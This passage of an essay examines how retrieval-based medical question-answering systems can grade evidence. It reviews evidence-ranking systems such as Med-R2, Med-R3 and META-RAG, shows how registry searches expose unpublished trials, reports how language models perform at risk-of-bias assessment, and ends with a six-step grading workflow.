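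Reviewers can see most of these problems in the studies they have, but publication bias concerns studies they don't have. *Core GRADE 4* advises reviewers to suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry. That advice would have cast doubt on the antidepressants in Turner's 2008 comparison, whose trials averaged about 170 patients. But it would cast the same doubt on a company that had published all its trials, and it doesn't show how many trials are missing.

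### Three systems that rank evidence

The simplest way to bring grading into retrieval is to score each document by its type. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R2*, sorted documents into nine levels, with systematic reviews at the top, randomised trials next and expert opinion at the bottom. A top-level document gets nine points and a bottom-level one gets one. The software then calculates:

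score = evidence points × fit to the type of question × (1 + α × usefulness)

Usefulness is how much a document helps a small model predict a reference answer, and α is the weight given to usefulness. If two documents contradict each other, the system drops the one with the lower evidence level.

Med-R2 raised average accuracy from 53.3% with ordinary retrieval to 60.4% across four open models on a mix of medical exams and clinical cases. Besides re-ranking, the full system rewrites the question and generates worked reasoning. Adding the re-ranker alone improved accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, and study type is only one factor in the re-ranking.

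Another option is to train the model to look for better evidence. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a program rewards the better ones. In one stage, part of the reward depended on the average evidence level of the documents the model retrieved, scored from six points for a systematic review down to one for expert opinion. Including this reward raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters on nine tests only from 54.2% to 56.0%.

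DeepSeek-V3 assigned the evidence levels for Med-R3. On 150 documents, its labels agreed fairly well with those of two clinical researchers, with a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the trained model didn't always use the better evidence. Two physicians examined 300 questions that a larger version of the model had got wrong, and found that it had ignored high-quality evidence in 14% of them. For example, when asked which drug was most likely to cause low blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, it cited a 2020 observational study instead of a large randomised trial from 2023.

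Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, come closest to what a GRADE reviewer does. Their system retrieves 15 PubMed articles for each question and puts them through three checks:

- For reliability, an article gets one to seven points for its type and up to one more for being recent. A language model also judges its methods.
- For consistency, a model labels each article as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to each possible answer. The software works out how much each article adds to the disagreement, and removes those that add a lot unless they score well on reliability.
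- For fit, a model compares the patient in the question with the people, treatment and outcomes in the study.

The final score is reliability squared, multiplied by fit. With this system, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 44.0% of exam questions correctly, compared with 32.6% when it got a random selection of the retrieved articles. The paper's headline gain of 11.4 points is the difference between these scores, but the model scored 38.7% with no articles, so about half of the gain came from undoing the harm of poor retrieval. In a larger test of five sizes of Qwen model on 5,000 questions, META-RAG never beat answering from memory by more than about 2.5 points, and one small model did worse with it. The check for fit to the patient seems to have mattered most. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 34.7% without it, to 38.7% without the consistency check and to 40.0% without the reliability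 check.

None of the three teams reports a test on deliberately skewed literature. Their exams couldn't have revealed the problem either, because exam answers follow the published consensus. A system that exaggerated the benefit of antidepressants by a third would still choose an antidepressant for a depressed patient and lose no marks.

Removing documents that disagree could even make a skewed literature worse. A pooled analysis and a Cochrane review, both top-level evidence, once supported the claim that oseltamivir prevented complications, while the warning about missing trials came in a comment from one paediatrician. An evidence hierarchy would class the comment as expert opinion, and a filter that resolves conflicts by rank might well discard it. Evidence balancing, which keeps passages from both sides, might have kept it.

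### What a registry search adds

Ranking by study design also fails in the earlier example of ten equal trials. Four were unpublished, so the visible average was 0.35 when the true average was 0.25. The six visible trials are all randomised, so they all rank high and the average stays at 0.35. A systematic review that pooled them would rank higher still and report the same wrong average. If a consistency filter removed the one visible trial that found a much weaker effect than the others, the average would rise to 0.40.

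Now suppose that the system also searches a trial registry and finds ten entries. Four of the trials finished years ago, with no posted results and no matching paper. The system doesn't know what they found, but it can calculate how much they could matter:

overall effect = (6 × 0.35 + 4 × *m*) ÷ 10

Here *m* is the average effect in the missing trials. The overall effect is still 0.35 if *m* equals the average in the published trials, and 0.21 if *m* is zero. The benefit would disappear only if *m* were −0.525, which would mean the drug did considerable harm in those four trials.

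How much the missing trials should lower certainty depends on the claim. They probably don't change the answer to whether the drug works at all, but they could easily change the answer to whether its effect is at least 0.30, because an average below 0.225 in those trials would bring the overall average below 0.30. A reviewer can justify a lower rating for the second claim without knowing the missing results or why nobody published them.

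Some trials are missing for innocent reasons, such as having finished only last month or stopped early because too few patients joined. The system should therefore count only trials whose results are overdue, and weight them by the number of patients they enrolled.

Registries also have gaps. In Turner's follow-up on newer antidepressants, none of the six unpublished trials had a registry number in the team's list, so a registry search might have missed them all. A system should therefore also search regulators' files, although these mainly cover trials that companies ran to win approval and won't include a university's trial of an old drug.

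Matching registry entries to papers is easy when the paper gives its registration number, but chatbots have done badly at looking up trial records. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026), Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues asked four models to find trial protocols. The models identified the registration numbers correctly but failed to fetch the protocols, even though these were public. The researchers used ordinary web chats in spring 2025 with no additional features switched on, so the models may have had no way to fetch them. Conventional software can look up a registry entry by number without a language model. A model would be more useful when a paper omits the number and the match depends on comparing the drug, sponsor, dates and number of patients.

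### Can models do the grading?

Grading a body of evidence requires judging the risk of bias in each trial. With Cochrane's original tool, RoB 1, reviewers judge each of several kinds of bias directly. With its successor, RoB 2, they answer up to 22 factual questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into ratings for five areas, and the overall rating is generally the worst of the five.

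Nyrhi and colleagues compared the four models with published human judgments on 200 trials. Kappa was 0.27 to 0.39 with RoB 1, which is only fair agreement, and 0.06 to 0.13 with RoB 2, which is barely better than chance. But trained reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with one another on RoB 2, so the models had an unreliable standard to match. Agreement can also vary widely with the choice of reviewers. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), the models' ratings for selective reporting matched those of the study's own reviewers 93.8% of the time and Cochrane's 73.8% of the time. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) reports that the model agreed with humans overall more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each other, but clearly less often than the best pairs, who agree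 about 80% of the time.

Models assess risk of bias better when the assessment tool only requires them to find explicit statements in the text. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) cites accuracy above 85% on a modified version of the original Cochrane tool.

Where models and humans disagree, the models are usually stricter. Most models in Nyrhi's test found at least some concerns in the majority of trials, yet they identified only 5% to 55% of the trials that humans had rated as high risk under RoB 2. If an answering system attaches a warning to nearly every trial, the warnings don't help a doctor tell RECOVERY from a badly run study. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, from November 2026, also found models too strict, partly because they compared real studies with an ideal design that is often impractical.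 It cites a test that concluded that GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 still needed human oversight.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested ten models on 860 trials to find where their reasoning fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, almost always identified which RoB 2 questions applied (98.9%), but its answers, its ratings for each area and its overall rating all followed the rules in only 45.1% of cases. For several open models, that figure was close to zero. In a separate test with RoB 1, models that had found the right passage still gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time.

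The inconsistency is easy to remove because RoB 2 has fixed rules for turning answers into ratings. A model can answer the factual questions and an ordinary program can apply the rules, but this doesn't correct errors in the model's answers.

There is much less evidence on whether models can assign a complete GRADE rating. The grading prompt that Polzak and colleagues tested is weak evidence on this, because its table mostly ranked study types. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) describes an attempt to build a tool for full GRADE ratings. Guyatt's group has found that a reviewer still has to make many of the choices, including the exact question, how large an effect would matter to patients, and how much high-risk evidence is too much. The tool's output will have to include reasons for its key decisions so that a person can check them. This requirement seems right, since the ten-trial example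 shows that the same evidence can deserve different ratings depending on the size of effect in question.

### Does grading favour whoever can afford large trials?

One objection to grading is that it benefits the companies whose influence it is supposed to limit. A company can pay for large trials of a patented drug, but hardly anyone has a financial reason to run one on an old generic, a diet or an exercise class. Under GRADE, the evidence for the drug may then be rated high certainty and the evidence for the exercise class low, and a hurried reader may take "low certainty" to mean "doesn't work".

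Defenders of GRADE can reasonably reply that large trials give more precise answers, whoever pays for them, and that ignoring this would leave patients worse off. A low rating describes the evidence rather than the treatment. Panels consider costs, feasibility and patients' preferences separately from certainty, so they can recommend a cheap, safe treatment on weak evidence. Public money can also pay for large trials of cheap drugs, as it did for dexamethasone.

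This is a better defence of GRADE than of ranking documents by study type. A guideline panel sees the small exercise trials and can decide what to do about them. A retrieval system may rank them below its cut-off, and then the model might never mention exercise. To avoid this, an operator could search separately for each reasonable treatment and only then compare the certainty of the evidence. The answer should also distinguish a treatment that nobody has tested in a large trial from one that large trials found ineffective.

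### A workable sequence

A system that answers questions about treatments could combine these methods in six steps:

1. Restate the question as a group of patients, a treatment, a comparator and an outcome, and decide how large an effect would matter.
2. Search trial registries and regulators' reviews for every relevant trial before searching the journals.
3. Match each trial to its papers and posted results. Treat several papers on one trial as one source, remove retracted papers, and compare the outcomes the researchers declared with those they published.
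4. Grade the evidence for each outcome. A model answers the factual questions and quotes the sentence behind each answer, a program applies the rules, and a person checks any judgment that would change the rating.
5. Count the trials whose results are overdue, and recalculate the effect on the assumption that they found nothing.
6. Give the answer with its certainty and the main reason for any lower rating.

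Grading evidence this way is too slow to do while a doctor waits. But most questions concern a limited number of common treatments, so an operator could prepare the ratings in advance and update them when a registry entry or a paper changes. That would also give human reviewers time to check the ratings.

For the drug with four missing trials, the answer might read: "Six published trials found an average effect of 0.35. Four more finished years ago and have not reported results. If those four found no benefit, the average across all ten would be about 0.21. The drug probably works, but there is only moderate certainty about how well."
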